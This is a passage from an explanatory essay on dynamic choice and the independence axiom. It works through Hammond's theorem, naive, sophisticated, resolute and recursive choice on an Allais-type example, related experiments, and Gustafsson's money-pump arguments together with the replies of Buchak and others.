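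Hammond's three axioms do not imply expected utility maximisation. His counterexample uses three outcomes, as when a patient ranks treatments by the chance of full recovery and uses the chance of partial recovery only to break ties. This ranking is complete and transitive, and it satisfies independence. But no utility function represents it, because no gain in the chance of partial recovery can make up for any loss in the chance of full recovery. To exclude such rankings, Hammond adds a continuity axiom. It says that if a move remains acceptable as the probabilities in a tree of fixed shape approach a limit, the move must also be acceptable at the limit. With this fourth axiom, the norm maximises expected utility.

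### Two meanings of "consequentialism"

Hammond and Machina both use the word "consequentialism", but for different premises. Machina uses it for the assumption that an agent who reaches a node treats the rest of the tree as a new tree and ignores the risks that it has already run. This is separability. The axiom that does this job in Hammond's theorem is consistency in subtrees. Here is how the terms line up:

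| Premise | Machina's term | Where it appears in Hammond's theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Separability | Consequentialism | Consistency in continuation subtrees |
| Reduction | Reduction | Part of consequentialism |
| Dynamic consistency | Dynamic consistency | No separate axiom; consequentialism does its work |

Hammond uses reduction when he multiplies the probabilities along each path of a tree to work out which distributions the tree makes achievable. In the 2022 paper, he lets the agent make a new plan at every node and counts only the move it then makes. He says that actual behaviour is therefore dynamically consistent by construction, even if the agent keeps abandoning its plans. An agent that plans to take S in the ticket tree and then takes R would violate Hammond's consequentialism rather than dynamic consistency, because it ends up with L2 in the tree but picks L1 when it can choose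 between the finished lotteries.

The difference in wording affects who disagrees with whom. In *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, Gul and Lantto (1990) quote Machina's complaint that arguments like Hammond's assume a version of the "very separability that non-expected utility maximizers reject". The complaint is a good one, but it applies to Hammond's consistency axiom, so someone could accept everything Hammond calls consequentialism and still agree with Machina.

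Hammond thinks his consistency axiom is almost a tautology. Once you reach a node, you face only the rest of the tree, and he argues that an earlier recommendation about what to do there is not in itself a reason to follow it. He allows that an earlier resolution might matter ethically, but he would then include it in the description of the consequences. He defends his consequentialism in the same way. Anything that matters can count as a consequence, and the doctrine has content only once we specify which consequences we mean. I think this broad notion of consequences makes the axioms easier to accept but the theorem less informative. If the consequences can include whatever an Allais chooser cares about, the theorem may no longer rule out the Allais choices.

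In the 2022 paper, Hammond also derives a version of the sure-thing principle for events without known probabilities, so the theorem applies to Ellsberg's urn too. He describes the whole theory as a way to avoid consequences that one could have predicted one would regret, and supports it with a story that Savage told after realising that his own Allais choices violated independence. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, bringing the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. He then reflects that if he already had the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio, and decides that he has made an error.

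The story works because the radio is worth the same to him however he pays for it. A committed Allais chooser would say that a guaranteed million is different. Taking R in the ticket tree means giving up the guarantee, and in a straight choice between R and a million they may not care about the guarantee enough to refuse R.

### Which premise to give up

The argument shows that an agent can't satisfy all three premises and violate independence. Given any two of the premises, the third is equivalent to independence in trees like this one. For instance, if reduction and separability hold, the agent's plans match its later choices in every such tree if and only if its preferences satisfy independence. Economists including Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *Atemporal dynamic consistency and expected utility theory*, and Volij (1994), in *Dynamic Consistency, Consequentialism and The Reduction of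 Compound Lotteries*, examined these connections in the early 1990s.

Allais preferences are compatible with any two of the premises. Lotito describes three types of agent who each give up only one premise. The first abandons its plans, the second gives up separability, and the third gives up reduction. Segal (1997), in *Dynamic consistency and reference points*, studies agents who keep reduction and dynamic consistency and have a separate preference relation for each node. He argues that their preferences need not converge to expected utility, though each updated preference must have one straight indifference curve of the kind expected utility requires.

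An agent could also weaken separability instead of dropping it. Gul and Lantto consider an agent that reaches a later node where the lottery that was best at the start is still available, along with nothing that wasn't available then. They argue that such an agent has no cause for disappointment or elation, so choosing that lottery should still be acceptable. They prove that this weaker condition is equivalent to betweenness for agents whose behaviour in trees maximises a continuous preference over lotteries that always favours better odds. Betweenness means that an agent indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two. It is weaker than independence and is compatible with many of the observed violations of expected utility.

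The running agent violates even betweenness. It values a 66.9% chance of $5M at 1, the same as a sure million, but it values a coin toss between the two at only 0.834. Suppose it can take the million now or toss a coin. On tails it gets the 66.9% chance, and on heads it chooses between that chance and the million. If it tosses the coin and keeps to its best plan, it must turn down the million on heads, even though the million was one of its best options at the start and is still available. So anyone who defends the running agent by giving up separability has to give up quite a lot of it.

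How much a premise demands also depends on how it is defined. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2020) uses a common definition of dynamic consistency for choices without known probabilities. Under this definition, an agent who learns that event E has happened prefers act f to act g exactly when, before learning it, the agent would have liked to replace g with f in the cases where E happens. If f and g have the same results whenever E happens, the replacement changes nothing, so the agent must be indifferent between them after learning E, however much they differ when E doesn't happen. Economists in this literature call this consequentialism, and here it follows from dynamic consistency alone. But the definition assumes that the agent has a single set of preferences after each event, whatever was at stake if the event didn't happen.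 An agent who gives up separability would deny that it has such preferences.

So an agent who violates independence must reject at least one of the theorem's premises, but the theorem does not show that rejecting any of them is irrational. Someone who is more confident in the Allais choices than in separability can use the same theorem to conclude that separability is false. To persuade them otherwise, a defender of independence needs to show that rejecting separability leads to a result they already want to avoid.

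Steele (2010), in *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?*, looks for such a cost. She criticises Hammond's argument and proposes a related one that she thinks better achieves his aim. It is modelled on a diachronic Dutch book, a series of bets over time that an agent accepts one by one and that together lose it money whatever happens. For those who deny that sure losses are important, she turns to an argument by the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld that distinguishes theories that relax independence from those that relax the ordering of options. She says its force comes from how we model an agent's future choice between branches that it finds equally good, and she considers how one might still resist the conclusion. The agent in our running example has a complete ordering and violates only independence, so whether it faces a sure loss depends on what it does when it reaches the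 choice node.

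## Four ways of choosing over time, worked through

Decision theorists have described four methods the agent might use when it gets there. Naive and sophisticated choice go back to a 1956 paper by the economist Robert Strotz. According to Lotito, Strotz was studying consumers who plan their spending and later want to depart from the plan. McClennen proposed resolute choice as an alternative to both, and recursive choice comes from Segal's work on two-stage lotteries. All four methods can start from the same preferences between one-stage lotteries, but in the tree below they lead to three different prospects between them.

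### The tree

The agent holds $1M and can first pay $10,000 to leave with $990,000. If it doesn't pay, it enters the earlier ticket tree. On 89 of the 100 tickets it keeps its million. On the other 11 it can either keep the million (S) or swap it for R, a 10/11 chance of $5M.

The agent has three plans, which it values at the start as follows:

| Plan | Final prospect | Value | Equally good sure sum |
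|---|---|---|---|
| Go on, decline the swap | $1M for sure (L1) | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| Pay | $990,000 for sure | 0.995 | $990,000 |
| Go on, accept the swap | L2 | 0.992 | about $985,000 |

(Since utility is the square root of the sum in millions, squaring a value gives the equally good sure sum.)

If one of the 11 tickets comes up and the agent considers the swap by itself, R is worth (10/11)² × 2.236 = 1.848, the same as about $3.4M for sure, and the million in hand is worth 1. The agent now strongly prefers the plan it ranked last at the start.

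The agent's utilities and risk function haven't changed. At the start, the lost guarantee outweighs the added chance of $5M, as it did in the one-off choice between L1 and L2. At the choice node, the chance of $5M is 10/11, so the gain is worth 1.022 and the risk of getting nothing subtracts only 0.174.

### Naive choice

A naive agent picks the plan that now looks best without asking whether it will follow through. Here that plan is to go on and decline the swap. The agent expects to keep the whole million without paying, so it refuses to pay at any price.

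On 89 tickets it does. On the other 11 it reconsiders the swap, finds R much better than S, and accepts. So before the draw the agent actually faces L2, which it ranked last of the three. Hammond's potential addict, if he is naive, ends up with his last choice in the same way.

The naive agent doesn't do badly in dollars, because L2 pays $1.39M on average, $400,000 more than the agent would have had after paying. But it has lost the guarantee, which matters by its own standards. It now has a 1% chance of ending up with nothing, and at the start it would have paid nearly $15,000 to avoid L2.

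### Sophisticated choice

A sophisticated agent starts at the end of the tree and works backwards. It would accept the swap if it could, so it rules out "go on, decline the swap" as a plan it won't carry out. Going on would therefore give it L2, valued at 0.992, while paying would give it $990,000, valued at 0.995, so it pays.

The agent would pay at most about $15,000 to exit, the difference between $1M and the sure sum it values as much as L2. If the exit cost $20,000, the agent would have $980,000 left, worth 0.990 to it, so it would go on and accept the swap.

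The agent pays to protect itself from its own later choice. If it could bind itself for free to decline the swap, it would do so and keep the million. If it could neither pay nor bind itself, it would swap. Lotito points out that in trees with neither option, a sophisticated Allais chooser behaves like an expected-utility maximiser, even though it still makes the Allais choices between finished lotteries.

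Paying is a dominated plan, since going on and declining would leave the agent $10,000 richer on every ticket. Whether this makes the agent irrational is a question for the money-pump argument. The problem doesn't depend on this agent's particular formula or on the probabilities being known. Jaffray (1998), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, constructs a case from Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. The agent in that case gives black and yellow less weight than red because their shares are unknown.

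This version of Jaffray's case uses cents in place of his arbitrarily small sums. Somebody will toss a fair coin and draw a ball. Heads matches black and tails matches yellow. The agent can take a bet now that pays $100 if the ball matches the coin, plus one cent whatever happens. Or it can wait for the toss and then choose between a bet that pays $100 if the ball is red and a bet that pays $100 if the ball matches the coin. The second of these also pays two cents whatever happens.

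Before the toss, the chance of a match is exactly 1/3, however the 60 balls divide, because each of the two colours is equally likely to be the one that counts. After the toss, the agent faces a bet on black or on yellow, with unknown odds, and prefers to bet on red. A sophisticated agent foresees this, so it values waiting the same as a one-in-three chance of $100. It takes the bet on offer now, which is worth a cent more than that. If it had waited and bet on the matching colour, it would have had one cent more in every case.

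### Resolute choice

A resolute agent compares the plans at the start, picks the best one and keeps to it. The agent in the running example goes on without paying, and if one of the 11 tickets comes up, it declines the swap. It ends with $1M whatever happens, which is the prospect it ranked first.

To do so, it has to turn down R at a moment when R, taken alone, would be worth $3.4M to it. The two main accounts of how this works differ in what the agent thinks at that moment. McClennen's resolute agent still sees that it would take R if it came to the decision fresh, but acts on its earlier resolve anyway. Machina's agent still counts the risk it has already borne from the 89 tickets, so it compares the lotteries over the whole tree, L1 and L2, rather than S and R. Their values are 1 and 0.992, so the agent prefers to decline R. Lotito regards the two accounts as substantially equivalent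 because they lead to the same choices.

On either account, the decision depends on tickets that can no longer be drawn. If those 89 tickets had paid nothing, the agent would have accepted the swap at the same choice node, because it prefers L4 to L3.

This makes resolute choice laborious in larger trees. A sophisticated agent can settle each choice node separately, starting with the last, but a resolute agent has to compare complete plans. If ten different tickets each led to a different yes-or-no offer, the sophisticated agent would make ten comparisons, while the resolute agent would have 1,024 plans to compare. Jaffray warns that comparing every plan may be infeasible even in medium-sized problems.

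His remedy is a less demanding rule for each node, which he calls justifiable choice. The agent never makes a move that belongs only to dominated plans, and otherwise chooses in the sophisticated way. The running agent would then never pay for the exit. But it would still accept the swap, because L2 brings $5M on ten of the tickets and is therefore not dominated. So the rule would keep the agent from a dominated plan but leave it with a prospect that it ranks below paying. Jaffray also shows that in a bigger tree, moves that are each justifiable can add up to a dominated plan, so he proposes closer cooperation between the agent's earlier and later selves.

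### Recursive choice

A recursive agent also works backwards, but it values the tree in stages. It replaces each lottery at the end of a branch with the sure sum it finds equally good, then values the simplified tree.

At the choice node the agent would take R, so it replaces the node with $3.4M. The tree is now an 11% chance of $3.4M and an 89% chance of $1M, which the running agent values at

1 + 0.11² × (1.848 − 1) = 1.010.

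This beats both $990,000 and the $1M it would have by declining. So the agent doesn't pay, plans to swap, and swaps if it can. It never wants to change its plan.

But the agent's final probabilities are those of L2, which it values at only 0.992 when a single draw settles everything. The same final lottery is worth as much to the agent as a sure $1.02M when played in two stages, and about $985,000 when played in one. The recursive agent therefore prefers a sure million to L2 played in a single draw, but prefers the lottery to the million if a first draw decides whether one of the 11 tickets has come up and R is played only if it has.

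The difference comes from where the agent counts the chance of getting nothing. In the one-stage lottery, that chance makes $0 the worst outcome, so $1M is no longer guaranteed. In the two-stage version, the agent has already counted that chance in valuing R, and it still values R at more than $1M. When it turns to the first stage, it therefore treats $1M as the worst outcome and the 11 tickets as pure gain.

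Splitting the lottery in a different place can remove the difference. Suppose the first draw decides only whether the agent gets nothing, which has a 1% chance. If it doesn't, a second draw gives it either $5M, with a 10/99 chance, or $1M. The recursive agent values the second draw at 1.0126 and the whole lottery at 0.99² × 1.0126 = 0.992, the same as when the lottery is resolved in one stage. The values match because r(p) = p², and squaring the product of two probabilities gives the same result as multiplying their squares. This split removes the difference only because the first draw separates getting nothing, which has utility 0, from all the other outcomes.

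Segal's 1990 paper provides the theory behind this method. It drops reduction but keeps compound independence, so replacing the lottery in one branch with a better one always improves the two-stage lottery. The agent in the running example prefers R to S, so as long as the stages stay separate, it must also prefer an 11% chance of R to an 11% chance of S when both otherwise leave it with $1M. Its plan therefore matches its later choice in this tree. It still violates the ordinary independence axiom, because that axiom concerns final probabilities and the agent prefers L1 to L2.

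### The methods side by side

The table also includes an expected-utility agent with the same utility function. The agent values R at 2.033 and S at 1, so it accepts the swap. It values continuing at 0.89 + 0.11 × 2.033 = 1.114, equivalent to about $1.24M for sure. It assigns the same value to L2 as a one-stage lottery, so it makes no difference whether it plans from the start of the tree or the end.

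| Method | Pays $10,000? | Swaps if it can? | Final prospect | Premise given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | No | Yes, after planning not to | L2 | Dynamic consistency |
| Sophisticated | Yes | It would, but has left | $990,000 for sure | Reduction: choosing step by step differs from settling everything at the start |
| Resolute | No | No | $1M for sure | Separability |
| Recursive | No | Yes, as planned | L2 | Reduction: the stages of a lottery affect its value |
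| Expected utility | No | Yes, as planned | L2 | None |

The entry for sophisticated choice depends on how dynamic consistency is defined. Lotito counts the sophisticated agent as dynamically consistent because it carries out every plan it adopts. The agent instead gives up the principle that the timing of its choices shouldn't matter. It would keep the million if one decision at the start settled everything, but it pays because it must choose step by step. Jaffray's definition requires an agent to carry out the plan that looks best at the start, whether or not it expects to do so. The sophisticated agent violates this requirement, as does the naive one.

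The naive, recursive and expected-utility agents all refuse to pay and all swap, so someone who only watched them move through this tree couldn't tell them apart. If each agent had to commit itself before the draw, the naive agent would commit to keeping the million, and the other two would commit to the swap. Offering those two L1 or L2 in a single draw would then distinguish them, since only the expected-utility agent would take L2.

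### How people choose in such trees

Economists have run experiments of this kind with real money. Most use a tree in which the unlucky tickets pay nothing, because people's choices in such trees show the common ratio effect. *Are Bygones Bygones?* (Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer, 2010) gives a typical example. About 53% of subjects preferred an 80% chance of £12 to £8 for sure. When both chances were a twentieth as large, 88% preferred a 4% chance of £12 to a 5% chance of £8.

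The running agent wouldn't switch like this, because scaling down both chances multiplies both values by the same amount. The second way of splitting L2 was harmless for the same reason. So these experiments test the premises and methods on people whose preferences differ from the running agent's.

Suppose a person prefers a sure £8 to a gamble, but would prefer the gamble if the chances of winning were small in both options. They must first survive a draw that will probably leave them with nothing. If they have to commit before the draw, they will gamble, unless they are recursive. If they choose after surviving it, they will play safe, unless they are resolute. So if people who commit before the draw gamble more often than people who choose after it, that is evidence that some of them are naive or sophisticated choosers.

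Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, found such a gap. They broke the common ratio effect down into four principles of dynamic choice and tested them with real payments, using a design that didn't assume any of the four. Only timing independence failed. It requires people who must commit before a chance event to commit to whatever they would have chosen after it, which is Raiffa's question about 8:55 and 9:05. The failure of timing independence counts against dynamic consistency, or against the part of reduction that makes the moment of choosing irrelevant.

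The same experiment also had a group who faced the choice with no earlier draw. In *Dynamic Choice, Independence and Emotions*, Hopfensitz and van Winden report that people who committed in advance took more risk than this group, and those who chose after surviving the draw took less, but neither difference was significant. Only the difference between committing in advance and choosing later was significant. The experiment therefore shows more clearly that timing independence failed than why it failed.

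Hopfensitz and van Winden's own experiment had the opposite result. They gave 192 students in Amsterdam €15 each to divide between keeping the money and investing in a project that returned two and a half times the stake with probability 1/2, and otherwise nothing. Some also faced a one-in-three risk of losing everything. Students without that risk invested 52% of their money on average. Those who invested before the risk was settled put in 66%, and those who invested after surviving it put in 61%. Timing independence held, since 66% and 61% did not differ significantly. But the difference between 52% and 66% was significant, which violates compound independence and so counts against recursive choice.

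The survivors' 61% did not differ significantly from the 52% either, with only 48 survivors and 37 students in the comparison group, so the experiment doesn't show which of the other groups the survivors resembled. Students could also divide their money as they liked, whereas the 1998 subjects chose one option or the other. Hopfensitz and van Winden suspect that feelings explain some of the disagreement between experiments. Students who had just escaped the risk, or were about to face it, reported more hope and anxiety than those who faced no such risk.

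The evidence on separability is more consistent. In *Are Bygones Bygones?*, 377 people each made at most one real choice, between £8 for sure and an 80% chance of £14. One group went straight to the choice. A second group first had to pick a square on a screen where six of the eight squares meant leaving with nothing. A third had to pick six of eight squares, one after another, without hitting the single losing square. The second and third groups therefore had the same 25% chance of reaching the choice. Cubitt and colleagues thought, though, that surviving six picks might put people in a better mood and make them more careful not to push their luck. On Machina's view, the survivors should have taken the gamble more often than the group that had faced no risk.

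Neither happened. The share who gambled was 56% with no earlier risk, 48% after one pick and 52% after six, and differences this small could easily be due to chance. With about 50 choosers in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. But when the same subjects answered hypothetical questions about finished lotteries, dividing the chances by five raised the share who gambled from 54% to 88%. If most of the survivors had been resolute, a shift of about that size should have appeared in their real choices. When asked to explain their choices, only 4 of the 144 people who made one mentioned anything that had happened earlier.

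Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues studied risks with unknown odds in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*. They asked people to choose before and after a signal in a variation on Ellsberg's urn. Most of the people who disliked unknown odds also satisfied separability. Outside the laboratory, contestants on the game show *Deal or No Deal* do seem to take more or less risk depending on their earlier luck. Cubitt and colleagues reply that lucky and unlucky contestants face different prizes and offers, so contestants with different histories never face the same choice.

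Hey and Paradiso (1999), in *Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence*, asked 40 students to bid for the chance to play decision problems. In one problem, the better plan gave a 24% chance of £12. The students bid an average of £4.51 for a version in which they would choose after the first draw, £3.92 for a one-stage version and £2.42 for a version in which they had to commit to a plan before the first draw. None of the four methods predicts this. A sophisticated person with a conflict should pay extra for commitment, as the running agent does, and the other methods give no reason to bid less for it. But the bids were so high that they are hard to trust as valuations. In another problem, the students bid an average of £7.77 for a gamble whose better plan paid £2.40 on average.

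*Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, by Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, found more demand for commitment. It compared people's plans with their later choices, using brokerage records and experiments. People took on risk intending to continue after gains and stop after losses. They then sold too early when they were ahead and chased their losses when they were behind, much as a naive chooser abandons its plan. Yet more people accepted the risk when they could commit to their original strategy, so some apparently foresaw that they wouldn't otherwise keep to it.

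## The money pump against violating independence

If the agent in the running example looks ahead, it pays $10,000 to leave the ticket tree, although it could have gone on, declined the swap and kept the whole million. This is a money pump, a decision problem in which an agent's preferences lead it to pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knows from the start which offers it will get. Gustafsson argues that rational agents satisfy independence, because anyone who violates it would fall for a money pump in some possible situation.

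### How the pump works

Suppose an agent prefers X to Y but also prefers YpZ to XpZ, where YpZ is a lottery that gives Y with probability p and Z otherwise, and XpZ is the same lottery with X in place of Y. The agent starts with YpZ.

Gustafsson adds a minus sign to a prospect to stand for a slightly worse version of it, in which the agent is certain to have a little less of something it cares about. Money is convenient, but an hour of lost sleep would do. The agent prefers YpZ to XpZ by some margin, so there is a price small enough that it still prefers Y⁻pZ⁻ to XpZ. An exploiter then makes up to two offers:

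1. Before the draw, the agent can pay the price and swap YpZ for Y⁻pZ⁻. If it does, no more offers follow.
2. If the agent refuses, and the event with probability p happens, it can swap Y for X. If the event doesn't happen, it gets Z.

A sophisticated agent reasons backward from the second offer, which it would accept because it prefers X to Y. Refusing the first offer would therefore leave it with XpZ. It prefers Y⁻pZ⁻ to XpZ, so it accepts the first offer and pays.

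If the agent had declined both offers, it would have kept YpZ. The same event decides the prize whether or not the agent pays. If the event happens, the agent gets Y⁻ instead of Y, and if it doesn't, the agent gets Z⁻ instead of Z, so the agent is worse off in every state.

In the ticket tree, X is the gamble R, Y is the safe option S, and Z is the million on the other 89 tickets. The agent in the running example would pay at most about $15,000, but agents with cyclic preferences can lose far more. Gustafsson builds a pump in which they pay over a million dollars, provided that adding the same sum to every outcome leaves the cycle intact. But he thinks the amount doesn't matter, because paying anything for something the agent could have kept for free is a sign of irrationality.

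### Testing the premises

The step from "this agent pays" to "this agent is irrational" relies on several premises:

- Backward induction: the agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account, at least at nodes it can reach without choosing irrationally.
- Unexploitability: a rational agent who knows the whole problem doesn't end up with a worse version of what it could have kept by turning down every offer.
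- A small price: if the agent prefers one prospect to another, it still does when the first gets worse by some small amount.
- Separability: closed branches don't affect the agent's choice.
- Possibility: the tree could occur.
- Invulnerability: if some preferences would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in any possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation.

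Backward induction is controversial in long problems because it can require an agent to trust its later judgement at a node it could only have reached by choosing badly. Gustafsson avoids this by using trees in which the recommended move is the last choice the agent makes. Suppose refusing the first offer were rational. The agent would then still be rational at the second offer, and would expect to be, so it would take X. Refusing would therefore mean choosing XpZ over something the agent prefers, so refusing is irrational.

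Arif Ahmed has proposed a rule called self-regulation, under which an agent avoids, if it can, any move that might lead to a prospect it would have rejected in a direct choice at the start. The rule doesn't help here because paying and refusing both lead to such a prospect, and the agent prefers the one it gets by paying.

A naive agent doesn't pay in this tree, since it expects to decline the second offer. But an exploiter could use a different pump. A naive Allais chooser who prefers R to S starts with L2, and the exploiter sells it L1 for a small fee before the draw. If one of the 11 tickets comes up, the exploiter offers it R in exchange for S. It accepts, so it is back to L2 minus the fee. A sophisticated agent would foresee the swap and refuse to buy L1.

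The small-price premise might fail for an agent who cares only about things that come in whole units, such as coins, and won't give up even one to get something it slightly prefers. Gustafsson replies that the exploiter can ask for a small chance of a coin instead. The agent then loses a coin only sometimes, but the exploiter still risks nothing.

The possibility premise is safe to assume when the outcomes are sums of money, but less so when an outcome's description mentions the alternatives. For example, "nothing, after turning down a sure million" can't be a prize in a decision tree where nobody offered the million. An agent that cares about what it turned down may therefore have preferences that can't be tested with a money pump.

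Invulnerability lets Gustafsson ignore how rare money pumps are. He thinks there is no rational luck, meaning that whether an agent is rational shouldn't depend on which situations it happens to meet. He also says that his argument against cyclic preferences doesn't aim to show that they are likely to have bad effects, and the same goes for his argument against violating independence. That is reasonable in a theory of rationality, but it makes the conclusion harder to use in a prediction. An agent that never meets an exploiter with the right set of offers will never suffer the losses that would give it a reason to change.

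Separability excludes the resolute agent, who would turn down both offers and keep YpZ. Gustafsson defends this premise in a separate argument against resolute choice.

The pump also relies on reduction to equate the two-stage lottery an agent faces after refusing the first offer with the one-stage lottery XpZ. A recursive agent rejects that equivalence, so it refuses to pay and takes the swap, as it did in the ticket tree. Using the pump against recursive agents therefore requires first showing that the stages of a lottery shouldn't matter.

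### Weak and strong independence

The pump works against agents who prefer X to Y but prefer YpZ to XpZ. Ruling out that combination gives only a weak version of independence. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires a stronger version, under which anyone who prefers X to Y must prefer XpZ to YpZ. An agent who prefers X to Y but is indifferent between the two mixtures violates only the strong version.

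In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, Gustafsson (2020) invents a theory to prove that the weak version of independence can't replace the strong one in the theorem. In this theory, every outcome is good, neutral or cancelling. The value of a prospect is its chance of a good outcome minus its chance of a cancelling one, or zero if that would be negative. A sure good outcome is worth 1 and a sure neutral one is worth 0, but if each is mixed half and half with a cancelling outcome, both mixtures are worth 0. The theory satisfies completeness, transitivity, continuity and the weak version of independence, yet it isn't expected utility theory. Gustafsson doesn't find it plausible and uses it only as a counterexample.

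To establish the strong version, he adds the dominance principle that a lottery becomes worse if one of its prizes is made worse and the probabilities stay the same. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y but is indifferent between XpZ and YpZ.

1. Make X slightly worse, so that the agent still prefers X⁻ to Y.
2. By dominance, the agent prefers XpZ to X⁻pZ.
3. By transitivity, it also prefers YpZ to X⁻pZ.

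So it prefers X⁻ to Y, but prefers YpZ to X⁻pZ, and the original pump works against it. The theory with cancelling outcomes violates this kind of dominance, because if half of a lottery is already a cancelling outcome, replacing a good outcome with a neutral one in the other half doesn't lower the lottery's value.

Defenders of risk aversion have little reason to object to dominance. Buchak accepts a stronger principle, which the agent in the running example also satisfies. Completeness is harder to defend. An agent with incomplete preferences could prefer X to Y but neither prefer one of the two mixtures nor be indifferent between them. The 2020 paper concedes that arguments of this type don't seem able to establish completeness. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson also offers a money pump against incomplete preferences, so his case for strong independence depends on that pump succeeding.

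| Version of independence | What it requires | Premises added to those of the basic pump |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | If X ≻ Y, then not YpZ ≻ XpZ | None |
| Strong | If X ≻ Y, then XpZ ≻ YpZ | Completeness, transitivity, dominance |
| Two-way | X ≽ Y if and only if XpZ ≽ YpZ | The same, and that the agent prefers any prospect to a slightly worse version of it |

The agent in the running example violates even the weak version, since it prefers R to S and L1 to L2. The money pump against it therefore doesn't require the extra premises.

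### A separate pump for Allais and Ellsberg choices

An Allais chooser with no preference between S and R satisfies both the weak and the strong versions, so the basic pump doesn't apply. Gustafsson adapts an argument of Raiffa's into another pump for such people.

Suppose the Allais chooser would pay at least $2 to have L1 instead of L2, and at least $2 to have L4 instead of L3. A fair coin toss will give it L3 on heads and L2 on tails. Before the toss, it can pay $1 to receive no further offers. If it doesn't pay, then after the toss it can pay $2 to swap L3 for L4 if the coin landed heads, or L2 for L1 if it landed tails.

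The chooser would accept both swaps, so if it doesn't pay the $1, it will have an even chance of L4 or L1, minus $2. An even chance of L4 or L1 gives a 5% chance of $5M, a 50% chance of $1M and a 45% chance of nothing, exactly the same as an even chance of L3 or L2. Judged before the toss, the swaps therefore cost $2 and leave the overall odds unchanged, so the chooser pays $1 to avoid them. If it had turned down every offer, it would have had the same coin toss between L3 and L2 for free.

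The Ellsberg version starts with a bet on "red or yellow" if the coin lands heads and a bet on black if it lands tails. The chance of winning is exactly one half, however many of the 60 black and yellow balls are black. After heads, the Ellsberg chooser wants to swap to a bet on "black or yellow", and after tails, it wants to swap to a bet on red. These swaps leave the overall chance of winning unchanged, so the chooser pays in advance to avoid swaps it would later accept.

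This pump doesn't require completeness or transitivity, and its dominance principle is weak enough for Allais and Ellsberg choosers to accept, but it does require reduction. A recursive chooser values each side of the coin separately and sees an improvement on both. It refuses to pay the $1, then pays $2 after the toss and ends up with the same overall odds it started with. Gustafsson's principle doesn't forbid this, bad as it looks, because the swaps change which tickets win. On some tickets, the chooser is millions better off than if it had refused the swaps.

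The 2020 paper presents the same idea without an exploiter. Its main premise, which Gustafsson calls prospect guidance, is that a rational agent never follows a plan if it prefers the prospect of another available plan. Given this premise, the original ticket tree is enough to show that the agent in the running example is irrational. The agent prefers the plan to take S before the draw but prefers the plan to take R afterwards, so it violates prospect guidance whichever plan it follows. Together with invulnerability, this completes the argument for the weak version of independence.

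Prospect guidance, one of the argument's two premises, is demanding. It requires an agent to do well by its preferences both at the start and at every later node. Johanna Thoma has objected to money-pump arguments that combine two such standards. Gustafsson replies that the standards never conflict for expected-utility maximisers, so anyone for whom they do conflict is irrational. This reply works only against someone who already accepts both standards. A sophisticated agent accepts only the standard for later nodes, a resolute agent accepts only the standard for the start, and the reply gives neither of them a reason to add the other.

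### What the payment shows

Nobody in this debate thinks the sophisticated agent makes a mistake when it pays, given what it would do later. Gustafsson instead criticises the agent's preferences, because they are why it can't rely on itself to decline the swap.

Others see the payment as what an agent must pay to manage its later self. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz argues in *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995) that an agent who violates independence can avoid dynamic inconsistency either by using foresight or by adjusting its preferences to fit a plan it has adopted. McClennen and Machina, among others, had treated these approaches as rivals. Rabinowicz combines them in what he calls wise choice, which allows an agent to look ahead while recognising that having a plan may change what it later prefers. Wise choice requires giving up separability of preferences, so Gustafsson would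 object to it as he does to resolute choice.

The sharpest dispute is between Buchak and the philosopher Rachael Briggs. Briggs argues in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* (2015) that risk-weighted expected utility can lead people to adopt a strategy even though an available alternative has a better outcome in every possible state. Buchak agrees in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that choosing a dominated strategy is irrational when the better one is available, but she denies that the better one is available to a sophisticated chooser. Buying a baseball ticket with a dollar-off coupon beats paying full price wherever you sit, but someone without a coupon does nothing wrong by paying full price.

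Briggs answers that the agent can get the better result by making a series of choices, each of which it is able to make. A strategy can be available even if the agent can never choose all of it at once. Nothing would stop the agent in the running example from refusing to pay, waiting for the draw and then declining the swap.

Buchak thinks this answer mixes two pictures of what an agent is. On one, an agent is a series of momentary selves, who can influence one another with rewards and restrictions but can't choose for one another. Sophisticated choice makes sense on this picture, but each self is responsible only for its own move. On the other, the agent is a single thing that lasts through time. It can then choose a whole strategy and has no reason to treat its future choices as fixed, so it should choose resolutely and won't pay. A critic who calls the agent in the running example irrational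 has to use the first picture to predict that it will pay and the second to blame it for paying.

She supports this with a game between two people who have the same preferences, one choosing before some information arrives and the other after. Each makes the best choice available given what the other will do, but they end up with a result that both like less than one they could have reached together. Most theorists would call that unfortunate without calling either player irrational.

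Gustafsson considers a similar defence by the philosopher Brian Hedden, based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each act sensibly and both end up worse off. He replies that those players have different preferences, whereas the agent in a money pump has the same preferences throughout, so one would expect its earlier and later selves to coordinate. This reply is less convincing for independence than it first appears, because the agent's information changes even though its preferences between lotteries don't. Before the draw it is choosing between L1 and L2, and after the draw between S and R. The two selves are comparing different lotteries, so having the same preferences doesn't give them the same aim.

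So the pump doesn't prove to someone who holds Buchak's view that the agent is irrational. But it does show a disadvantage, because the sophisticated agent in the running example would pay thousands of dollars to lock in its later choice, which an expected-utility maximiser with stable utilities never needs to do. Buchak accepts that anyone who combines sophisticated choice with a ban on dominated strategies over time must reject her theory. She suggests that resolute choice may be the best response for people who see more unity between their own past and future selves than between different people.

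### Refusing free information

The same conflict can make an agent refuse free information. Refusing it never makes sense under expected utility theory. The best-known proof of this is by the statistician I. J. Good, from 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes two forerunners, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

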